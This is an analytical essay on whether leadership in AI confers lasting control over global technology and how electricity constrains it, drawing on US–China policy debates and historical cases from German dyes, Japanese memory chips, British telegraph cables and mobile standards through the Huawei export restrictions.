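# Does leadership in AI give lasting control over global technology, and how far does electricity limit it?

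## The claim that AI leadership gives lasting control, and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people used to think required human judgement, such as writing, translating, programming or recognising what is in a photograph. Most current systems use a model, a program whose internal settings come from processing very large amounts of data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. These models depend on power stations, chip factories, data centres (buildings full of computers) and the applications through which people use them. Policy writers call these layers the AI stack.

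For about a decade, politicians and company executives have argued that the country ahead in AI will shape the world's technology for decades, at everyone else's expense. This argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a lead lasts and turns into control over other countries' technology. The second is that the contest is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Electricity complicates both claims because AI uses a great deal of it, and a country that cannot power its data centres may gain little from its lead.

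### The claim and its critics

Vladimir Putin gave the claim its best-known form in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also called a monopoly in AI strongly undesirable, and promised that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how as it shares its nuclear technology. He expected a lead to bring power, but did not say that the leader would, or should, keep the technology to itself.

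American versions of the claim go further. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing an AI strategy, OpenAI sent in proposals signed by its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025). He urged the government to make sure that American-led AI prevails over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party, and to get as much of the world as possible to build on democratic countries' systems, which he called diffusion. In the same letter he conceded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", which fits badly with decades of control. He also looked forward to "positive-sum growth", in which everybody gains, and that fits badly with a zero-sum contest. Lehane asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material, without which, he warned, the race could be "effectively over". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*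 traces the same story through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Self-interest is a reason to discount the urgency of the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The White House published its AI strategy on 23 July 2025. The short version on its website, *AI Action Plan*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. In a preface quoted by Computer Weekly, Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His adviser David Sacks said the United States must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The longer text, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is more careful. It claims that the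 United States already leads in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, but it treats lasting control as something the government still has to build by turning that lead into "an enduring global alliance".

These American sources describe China's aims only at second hand. Lehane, a competitor, described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to become the global leader by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 article *AI's Economic Winners* mentions increased investment in AI-related technologies under China's latest five-year plan, as part of a drive for self-reliance. Self-reliance is a narrower goal than control, because a country can stop depending on foreign suppliers without gaining control over them.

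The political scientist Colin Kahl disputes the idea of a single race in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He divides the competition into four domains: the most advanced models; the data centres and chips that train and run them; influence over which technologies and standards the world uses; and the integration of AI into physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. He argues that an edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in another. American firms might therefore keep selling the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper and slightly weaker systems abroad and put AI into machines. Kahl calls this an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. He thought it more likely after December 2025, when Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

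The word "automatically" matters, because Kahl himself says that abundant computing capacity lets American companies train larger and more capable models, so an edge in his second domain does help in the first. It is still unclear how much an advantage in one domain carries over to another.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, takes a middle position. He accepts that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, meaning that the leader wins everything and the rest get nothing. Other states are in a different position, because they can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. They can use open models, which anyone may download and run, and which have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. But this is also a problem for his account of the two big powers. If a rival can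 match the winner's models within months, the winner's lasting advantage must come from something else, perhaps chips or the number of users.

### Ahead in what?

AI leadership can mean being ahead in models, in computing capacity, or in use across an economy. The ranking changes with the measure.

In January 2026, Kahl judged that the United States had a clear lead in AI models, though a narrower one than it had once seemed. He thought the best American and Chinese models already differed only marginally at drafting text, translating, routine programming and answering customers. By his figures, American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese firms around 10 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries studied used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in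 the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates, and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. But Microsoft counted users, and a country where many people occasionally use a chatbot may gain less than one where a few firms have rebuilt their work around AI.

Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the competition further, into at least five races, with separate ones for national security organisations and for the economy. The three-way division covers most of what matters for control. Chips are scarce physical goods, so a country that makes them can refuse to sell them. Models are files, and once a developer publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), nobody can take it back. Wide use at home makes a country richer, but it gives that country leverage over other countries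 only if they use its products too. The White House's phrase "largest AI ecosystem" covers chips, models and use together.

### How a lead could become control

Control here means the ability to set terms for other countries' technology or to deny it to them, and it is lasting if it holds for decades rather than a few years. There are three main ways to gain it.

The most direct way to gain control is to own a chokepoint, an input that few can supply and others cannot quickly replace. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have described how whoever runs a hub can cut chosen parties off from it. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* extends their idea to computing power, where Nvidia holds an estimated 88 percent of the world market in graphics processors for AI, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC has an even stronger hold on manufacturing. The United States has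 used this power since 2022 by restricting chip exports to China. China could use it against the United States, because Nvidia's chips need critical minerals and China dominates that market, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. A country can thus hold a chokepoint without leading in AI. Companies can hold one too, and the Council has raised the possibility that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute.

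Setting standards works more slowly. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, and a company whose patented methods go into one can charge its competitors for using them. The Action Plan uses the word "standard" more loosely. Sometimes it means rules that international bodies adopt, for instance on facial recognition. Elsewhere, the administration wants American AI to be the "gold standard", which is a matter of reputation and can change if buyers come to prefer other products.

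The third route is a large installed base, meaning the customers, machines and software that already run on a supplier's technology. Switching them to another supplier takes money and retraining, so the original supplier keeps them even when a rival's product is a little better. Lehane's diffusion amounts to building this base, which explains why the administration wants to export the whole stack to willing countries. The administration warns that those countries will turn to America's rivals if America fails to meet the demand.

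The first and third routes conflict, because each use of a chokepoint reminds the remaining customers that they could be cut off next. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud providers. His colleague Janet Egan noted that Trump had moved away from his predecessor's emphasis on restriction and towards promoting exports. That shift gives up some power to deny access in order to gain more customers.

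### Zero-sum contests and shared gains

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* summarises a common view among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) will use the advantage and win. Two invented examples show what the zero-sum part of that view means. In both, countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or build AI. The first number in each cell is A's gain or loss, and the second is B's.

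*A zero-sum contest, such as one for superiority*

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **A builds** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

*A contest in which both sides can gain, such as one for income*

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | +1, +3 |
| **A builds** | +3, +1 | +4, +4 |

The payoffs in every cell of the first table add up to zero. In the second, A does better when B builds, because A can buy B's medicines and software or copy its methods. The internet and satellite navigation were somewhat like this. Both began as military projects, as Scott recalls in *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, and both became useful nearly everywhere.

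Building is the better choice for each country in both tables, whatever the other does, so an observer who sees two countries racing can't tell which contest they are in. The tables differ in how much stopping B is worth to A. If both are building, stopping B raises A's payoff from 0 to +2 in the first table. In the second, it lowers A's payoff from +4 to +3, and A also spends money and goodwill to do it.

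An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger is the perception of a race, which could push every country to deploy unsafe systems and leave all of them worse off, an outcome that neither table includes.

### The military reply

Defenders of the zero-sum view have a good answer. Military strength is a positional advantage, meaning that it exists only relative to a rival. A thousand tanks are plenty against a hundred but too few against five thousand. If A cares only about its margin over B, we can subtract B's number from A's in each cell of the second table. The results are 0, −2, +2 and 0, which are exactly A's payoffs in the first table. A contest with shared gains becomes zero-sum when the players care only about who is ahead, as they have reason to when preparing for war.

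In the same 2017 speech, Putin predicted that a country whose drones have lost to the enemy's drones will have no choice but to surrender, according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). Wealth can be turned into military strength. At their peak in the Second World War, Allied factories made more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers, according to an article in Foreign Affairs (2023).

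Späth reports that planners using the Pentagon's AI-based Maven Smart System selected more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, and that in an earlier test 20 people using the system matched a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. These are large gains in speed, but they give little indication of whether the strikes achieved their purpose or how soon an opponent could field something similar.

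So the reply applies between countries that might fight each other, but has little force between, say, the United States and Singapore. It also doesn't show that an advantage will last, since a wholly positional advantage can still be brief. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, is sceptical of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, the obvious comparison, lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949.

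### Testing a lead

Talk of winning implies a finishing line. The space race at least had milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, but Scott argues that AI development is continuous and has no agreed end point. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council made a similar objection to the Action Plan, arguing that Americans will find it hard to say when they have won if they don't know where the race is going. Past and present leads can still be compared on four questions.

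1. How long did the lead last?
2. Could the leader deny the technology to others?
3. Could the others build around the denial?
4. Did their gain cost the leader?

The strongest form of the claim holds only if the answers to the four questions are "decades", "yes", "no" and "yes", in that order. Real cases may well give a different mix. A country might stay ahead for half a century without being able to deny anyone anything, which would make it prosperous but give it no control. Or it might deny a rival some vital part and so give that rival a reason to develop its own. The answer to the fourth question determines which of the two payoff tables applies, and it may differ between trade and defence within a single case.

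### Electricity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and it limits how many chips can run at once. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time, and it determines the fuel burned and most of the bill. Engineers measure the power of large sites in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, and a country's yearly energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a site drawing 1 GW without interruption uses 8.76 TWh a year. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) described a commitment to 10 GW of capacity under Stargate, its data centre programme. At full power all year, that capacity would use 87.6 TWh, but actual use would be lower because equipment does not always run at its maximum.

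A data centre also needs both power plants to generate electricity and transmission lines, substations and transformers to deliver it, and either can be inadequate even when the other is sufficient. In the Action Plan, the administration complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, and it discusses the grid under a separate heading. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the national total doesn't show whether a particular site can get a connection. Lehane warned that American transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. He asked the government to give data centres priority in the supply of gas turbines for generation and high-voltage transformers for delivery.

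AI uses electricity for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running data through it, and ends when the model is finished. Inference runs the finished model for its users, and continues for as long as people use it. Lehane noted that developers can now improve results by using more computing power during inference as well. Leading in the use of AI therefore adds to the demand for electricity, beyond what the developers of frontier models need. The International Energy Agency expects that data centres' consumption could more than double by 2030.

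Judging how far electricity held back a particular site requires knowing what was short, how long the shortage delayed the project, and what the owner paid to shorten the delay. The owner might have lacked generation or a grid connection, or might have had plenty of power but too few chips. The delay matters most in relation to the length of the lead. A two-year wait could erase a lead of a few months in models but would barely affect one that lasts decades. If owners can shorten the wait by spending more, for instance on expensive on-site generators, then electricity raises the cost of leading and favours whoever can afford it.

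## Earlier technological leads: industry before 1914 and Japanese chips in the 1980s

Political scientists have argued for decades about how new technology changes the ranking of great powers. The older answer is leading-sector theory. George Modelski and William Thompson developed it most fully, and Robert Gilpin held a related version. At any given time, a few new industries grow much faster than the rest, as cotton textiles did around 1800 and chemicals around 1900. Firms that make the breakthroughs in such an industry can charge high prices until foreigners catch up, and their country can spend the proceeds on more research and on its armed forces. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, has written that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line that a reviewer quotes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From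 Laboratory to Hegemony*. People who talk of winning an AI race usually reason similarly.

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thinks this emphasis is misplaced. According to the summary of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries, which a country can do without dominating any one of them. Such a technology, usually exemplified by steam power, electricity and computers, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other inventions more valuable. The gains arrive late, often decades after the invention, because firms have to reorganise their work and find people who understand the new machines. Ding therefore puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and courses that train large numbers of competent engineers.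 These included night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the late twentieth century.

Applied to AI, leading-sector theory focuses on whoever is ahead in models or chips, while Ding's theory focuses on whoever is ahead in using AI across an economy. Both explain which country ends up with the strongest economy, so they are not really theories of control.

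### Germany and the United States before 1914

By 1913 German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and were among the leading exporters of electrical equipment. According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have succeeded Britain. Instead, the United States overtook Britain, and Ding attributes this mainly to machine tools such as lathes, milling machines and grinders. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable metal parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Each new industry could buy machines developed for older industries and hire mechanics those industries had trained. Ding also credits American training, which produced many ordinary mechanical engineers, while Germany was better known for its top scientists.

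Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, reviewing Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), point out that, on Ding's account, the Americans gained more than the Germans even in chemicals, by using basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries. By Ding's count, as summarized by a *New Yorker* writer on Princeton University Press's page for the book, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

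That count is good evidence that a country can grow rich on other people's inventions. It is weaker evidence that machine tools were the reason, because the United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron ore. Ding mentions geography as a possible explanation, but one comparison of two countries can't rule it out.

The German lead in dyes gave little lasting control. When the First World War cut off supplies, British and American textile makers suffered a shortage for a few years, and then both countries built their own dye industries.

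### Japan's lead in memory chips

Japan is the most useful of Ding's cases because leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States, which it never did. Japan gained market share in semiconductors, and fastest in DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent.

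Several things helped Japanese chipmakers. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* describes a four-year joint research programme, originally of six companies, that developed new chip-making equipment. The chipmakers also had a large home market in televisions and other consumer electronics, which took 47 percent of the chips sold in Japan in 1984 but only 8 percent of those sold in the United States. DRAM suited a careful newcomer because one firm's chip works as well as another's, so buyers choose on price and reliability. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, American computer makers came to prefer Japanese chips for their quality.

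No single data series covers chips of all kinds for the whole period. The figures below come from Irwin, the museum, the Los Angeles Times (1991), the World Economic Forum's *How Japan's semiconductor industry is leaping into the future* (2023) and a Japanese ministry presentation that the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Differences of a point or two between sources are not meaningful.

*Share of the world market for all chips, in percent*

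| Year | Japan | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 25 | 57.7 (all North American firms) | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan; Los Angeles Times |
| Mid-1985 | about 45 | about 45 | Irwin |
| 1988 | 50.3 | – | World Economic Forum |
| 1989 | 52.1 | – | Los Angeles Times |
| 1990 | 49.5 | – | Los Angeles Times |
| 1993 | 40 | 43 | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* |
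| 2019 | 10 | 50 | Taipei Times |

Part of the rise in Japan's share after 1985 probably came from the stronger yen. Analysts usually add up chip sales in dollars, and Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989) gives an exchange rate of 238 yen to the dollar in 1985 and 130 in 1988. The same sales in yen were therefore worth 83 percent more in dollars. If Japanese firms priced half their sales in yen and nothing else changed, the exchange rate alone would have raised a 45 percent share to about 54 percent, a larger increase than the actual one. Most of the gains in DRAM came earlier and owe much less to the exchange rate.

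American chipmakers asked their government for help after prices collapsed. In 1985–86 American memory producers lost $2 billion and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Intel, Mostek and Motorola gave up making DRAM. On 31 July 1986 the two governments signed a five-year agreement. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices, known as dumping, and to help foreign producers win 20 percent of the Japanese market. In March 1987 Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement and announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports.

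The agreement hurt many Americans. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, calculated that its minimum prices guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, and that about 90 percent of that business was Japanese. Since the minimum prices did not apply in Japan, Japanese electronics firms could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign competitors. Bartl (2015), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, judges that the agreement ended the dumping and opened the Japanese market a little, but crippled the American electronics industry. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby against it in 1989. The two governments dropped the rules on dumping when they renegotiated in 1991. Foreign firms did reach 20.2 percent of the Japanese chip market at the end of 1992.

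The agreement is unlikely to explain Japan's decline, because it raised Japanese profits and Japan's market share kept growing for three years. New competitors and a change in demand mattered more. South Korean and Taiwanese firms had 10 percent of the world market by 1994, and Samsung took the lead in later generations of memory. Intel, which had left DRAM, became the world's largest chipmaker by selling microprocessors. DRAM prices then crashed. *90年代後半の日本半導体産業の特色*, an article on the Japanese industry in the late 1990s, reports that the DRAM market shrank from $40.8 billion in 1995 to $13 billion in 1998, and that Japanese chipmakers lost about a trillion yen in those three years. Japan's last DRAM maker, Elpida, entered court-supervised reorganisation in 2012 and passed to the American firm Micron, according to the SEAJ Journal (2012).

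Japan was ahead in chips overall for about eight years, and in DRAM for perhaps fifteen. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that American missiles depended on Japanese chips and that Japan could upset the military balance by selling them to Moscow. Japan never tried this. When DRAM prices soared in 1988, American buyers paid far more but could still get the chips.

Ding tries to explain why Japan's economy failed to overtake America's. He argues that computers spread faster and further through American businesses, especially services, because the United States trained more software engineers, and that this spread produced the productivity boom of the 1990s. The delay before the boom fits his theory. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

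However, the 1990s boom could also fit leading-sector theory, because American firms had regained first place in chips by 1993, before most of the boom.

David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, has a simpler explanation: Japan had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's, and so thinks it would have needed three times the American income per head to match American output. Ding replies that the fraction was about half, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 percent of American income per head and 71 percent of total American output. Those two percentages are inconsistent, because half the people at 85 percent of the income would produce about 43 percent of the output. The 71 percent probably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. If the true figure was closer to 43 percent, Kang's objection mostly holds.

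### British telegraph cables

Britain's older lead in undersea telegraph cables did bring control for decades. From the 1860s British companies laid most of the world's cables. They had the factories and ships, London investors supplied the capital, and the empire provided customers. In 1891 private companies, nearly all British, owned 107,546 of the world's 120,070 nautical miles of cable, or about 90 percent, according to the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. By then the cables were indispensable for governing the empire, according to King's Collections' *Submarine telegraphs*, although most of the traffic was private business.

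American, German and French firms competed on the North Atlantic from the 1880s, and governments laid their own cables. Even so, the Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* puts the cables held by British companies in 1921 at over 130,000 nautical miles, compared with 71,000 for American companies and 24,000 for companies from all other countries.

Britain used this position within hours of declaring war on Germany on 4 August 1914, when it sent a cable ship into the Channel to cut the German cables there. The Germans then had to rely on radio, which anyone could overhear, or on neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring the Americans into the war.

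Owning cables was only part of this, since cutting a rival's lines also requires command of the sea. But Germany's attempt to build around the British network had failed when Germany needed it. From the late 1920s, shortwave radio ended a British lead that had lasted about half a century and that rival cable companies had never broken. The Depression nearly bankrupted what was left of the cable business.

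In peacetime the cables benefited both Britain and the merchants of every nationality who paid to send messages over them, but in wartime Britain gained from them at Germany's expense. This case doesn't refute Ding, whose subject is economic growth. Britain kept its cables during the same decades in which it lost its industrial lead to the United States, so a country can fall behind economically and still hold a chokepoint.

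### What Ding concludes about AI, and what his reviewers doubt

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train the many engineers who would put AI to work in ordinary firms. He finds China well behind in software engineering and in businesses' use of information technology, despite its growing output of patents and papers. In an interview with The Wire China, he complained that political leaders fixate on the wrong things, chiefly on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China. He warns that shutting out Chinese students would deprive the United States of engineers it needs. The low American place in Microsoft's ranking of generative AI use counts against his view, but less strongly because he is concerned with firms.

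Drezner accepts the history but doubts that it helps anyone plan. He argues that people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, so a country that builds institutions for AI may have built the wrong ones if green energy turns out to matter more. Ding answers that researchers can already estimate how general a technology is, for instance by counting the patent fields that use its vocabulary. Wei and Solingen similarly object that Ding identifies effective training systems by looking at where the technology spread. A theory built that way is hard to prove wrong. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work, but says they all serve to widen the supply of engineers. His test of the idea on computerisation in a larger group of countries is a better answer.

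Wei and Solingen also object that Ding concentrates on conditions inside each country and may undervalue dependence on foreign platforms, standards and supply chains. Such dependence affects how much control a supplier keeps. A machine tool goes on working whatever its maker later decides, whereas telegraph customers needed the cable owner's cooperation for every message. Frontier models that run in their developer's data centres resemble the cable in this respect, while open-weight models, which Chinese firms now publish in quantity, are closer to the machine tool. Ding's history is mostly about things like machine tools, so it may understate the power of a company that can switch its service off.

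AI may also spread faster than electric motors did. Factories took decades to adopt motors, partly because the factories had to be rebuilt. A firm with computers and an internet connection can start using a new AI model the same day, although reorganising its work will still take time. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. If AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to install them, a country could adopt AI widely without first training a generation of engineers, and the American advantage that Ding describes would shrink. If they can also do the research that improves them, a lead in models might matter more than technological leads did in any of his cases.

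## Mobile network standards from GSM to 5G

To connect a call, a mobile phone and the nearest radio mast must follow the same standard for sharing the airwaves, encoding speech and passing the call between masts. Engineers have written a new generation of these standards roughly every ten years, and each time companies and governments have tried to get their own technology included. Mobile networks are therefore a good test of whether setting standards gives a country lasting control.

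### Europe's GSM and America's CDMA

In the early 1980s most western European countries had incompatible analogue mobile networks, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. National telephone authorities began planning a common digital system in 1982, and operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to build it. This system, GSM, became the main second-generation (2G) standard and launched commercially in Finland in 1991. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, gives much of the credit to the complicated coordination of companies and public authorities at several levels. He contrasts this with the United States, where the regulator let each operator choose among several incompatible digital systems.

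GSM gave European manufacturers a large home market, and operators elsewhere bought it because the equipment was cheap and customers could use their phones abroad. *Overcoming a Technological Discontinuity* (Palmberg and Martikainen, 2003) described GSM as the most widespread telecommunications standard in the world and attributed Nokia's international breakthrough largely to it.

The American alternative came from Qualcomm, then a small company in San Diego. GSM phones share a radio channel by transmitting in separate short time slots. In Qualcomm's system, code division multiple access (CDMA), many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies, and each signal carries a code that lets the receiver separate it from the others. This can fit more calls into the same frequencies. The American industry accepted CDMA as one of its standards in 1993 and South Korea made it the national system,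 but GSM sold far better worldwide.

### Writing a standard and earning from it

For the third generation (3G), which brought mobile internet access, Europe and Japan chose a wideband form of code division. Qualcomm had lost the 2G market, but its competitors now needed its patents. The value of those patents depended on how companies write a standard and license the patents in it.

Since 1998 mobile network standards have mostly been written in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which standards organisations from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and India run together. Its members are mostly companies. Their engineers submit written proposals to working groups, compare them in simulations and argue until hardly anyone objects. If they can't agree, the group can vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. 3GPP then publishes the specifications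 as a numbered release, which anyone may read. No government has a veto. A company gains influence by sending many good engineers and finding allies for their proposals.

Companies often propose their own patented methods for a standard, and a patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented method. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, report that GSM's designers worked hard to stop any single patent owner from blocking the standard, but that it still ended up with many essential patents. Motorola, an American company, owned more of them than anyone else and licensed them mainly in exchange for other firms' patents. That suited the few European companies with patents to trade and kept newcomers out.

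Standards bodies try to prevent this by asking patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise doesn't set a price, and companies decide for themselves which patents to declare essential, so courts have spent years on both questions.

Qualcomm left the businesses in which it competed with its licensees. In 1999 it sold its network equipment division to Ericsson, its main opponent in the dispute over 3G, and agreed to sell its phone business to Kyocera of Japan. It kept its patents and its chip business. For 3G phones it typically charged about 5 percent of the wholesale price, or $10 on a $200 phone, whether Nokia, Samsung or a Chinese firm had made it. If a manufacturer sold 100 million of these phones, Qualcomm collected $1 billion, so it wanted other companies to sell as many as possible.

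Qualcomm had less control than its income suggests, because it had promised to license its essential patents and governments could push royalties down. In 2015 China's competition authority fined it $975 million and made it calculate royalties on only 65 percent of the price of phones sold in China. The US Federal Trade Commission also sued over its licensing but lost on appeal in 2020.

### China's own standard, then a single one

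China tried to reduce its dependence on foreign technology with a 3G standard of its own, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned firm Datang developed with Siemens of Germany. The equipment was late, and the Chinese government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and the two foreign standards to the smaller operators. Around 200 million people eventually used TD-SCDMA, but even with this huge home market and the government's determined support, almost no operator abroad bought it. The project did train Chinese engineers, who took their experience into 3GPP.

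Two standards competed for the fourth generation (4G): LTE, which 3GPP wrote, and WiMAX, which Intel promoted. Before the outcome was clear, Kaufmann noted in *The Role Of Intellectual Property In Broadband Mobile Telecommunications* that patent conflicts over 2G and 3G had made the industry highly sensitive to who owned a standard. WiMAX was supposed to favour no vendor because it used new radio technology, but most operators preferred LTE because it followed on from their existing networks. Verizon, a large American CDMA operator, also chose LTE, and Qualcomm abandoned its own 4G candidate in 2008. LTE included a version for the type of frequencies China Mobile had been using, so China no longer needed a separate standard.

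3GPP wrote a single standard for 5G from the start. In 2016 its members disagreed about which codes to use to correct transmission errors. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, backed polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had invented. Qualcomm and Samsung backed an older American type. 3GPP chose polar codes for control signals and the American type for users' data. By 2021 Huawei had announced its own royalties of up to $2.50 for each 5G phone.

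### The American restrictions on Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to send them American goods, software or technology. The department called Huawei the world's largest telecommunications equipment producer (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). It cited alleged breaches of American sanctions and the risk that Huawei would use American technology against U.S. security interests. Officials also warned that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment for spying, which Huawei denied.

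The list left a gap because Huawei designed many of its own chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan, partly with American machines and software. In May 2020, a new rule required foreign manufacturers to get an American licence before supplying Huawei with certain chips (JD Supra, 2020). Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department closes Huawei chip ban escape hatches* reports that the Commerce Department then accused Huawei of working around the rule. On 17 August, the department further restricted Huawei's access to items made anywhere with American technology and added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the list (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020).

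The United States could do this even though it had lost the industry that Huawei led. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, none of them American, received 96 percent of the world's spending on mobile radio networks in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group* (2026). The chokepoint was chipmaking tools, which the network makers depended on.

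Huawei stayed in 3GPP despite the restrictions. Some American engineers stopped contributing at standards meetings because they feared that talking to Huawei's staff might count as exporting technology, so in June 2020 the Commerce Department exempted standards work from the restrictions.

Huawei's revenue fell by 28.6 percent, from 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 to 636.8 billion in 2021, based on figures in Capacity Media's *Huawei revenue falls 28.5% in a year as US sanctions continue* (2022). Nearly all of the decline was in phones and other consumer products, where revenue fell by almost half to 243.4 billion yuan, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021* (2022). Huawei had lost access to advanced chips and to Google's version of Android, and it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Sales to network operators fell by only 7 percent, according to Li's *Huawei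 Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* (2022). Huawei had stockpiled chips, and networks need far fewer of them than phones do. Profit rose by 76 percent, mainly because Huawei had sold assets.

Huawei's revenue recovered to 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, the second-highest on record, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain 'Steady'* (2026). The recovery took about four years and left revenue just short of the 2020 figure, without adjusting for inflation. It has also been expensive. Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that Huawei spent about 26 percent of its revenue on research in the first half of 2026 and still had no access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. By then it was again the largest seller of smartphones in China.

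### Where Huawei still sells

Huawei kept its lead in network equipment throughout. *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* (Kizhakedath, 2025) gives estimates from the research firm Dell'Oro Group for the first half of 2025, covering six types of equipment, including fixed networks.

*Share of telecom equipment revenue, first half of 2025, in percent*

| Supplier | World | World without China | World without North America |
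|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31 | 21 | 40 |
| Nokia | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Ericsson | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| ZTE | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Since Huawei sells almost nothing in North America, the difference between 31 and 40 percent implies that the region accounts for a little over a fifth of the world market. Despite losing that business, Huawei has raised its share of the whole market by roughly three points since the American campaign began, a Dell'Oro analyst told RCR Wireless News (*Telecom equipment market rebounds*, 2025). Protected demand in China explains only part of this gain, because Huawei also passed Nokia in 2024 to become the largest supplier outside China (Signal Integrity Journal, 2025).

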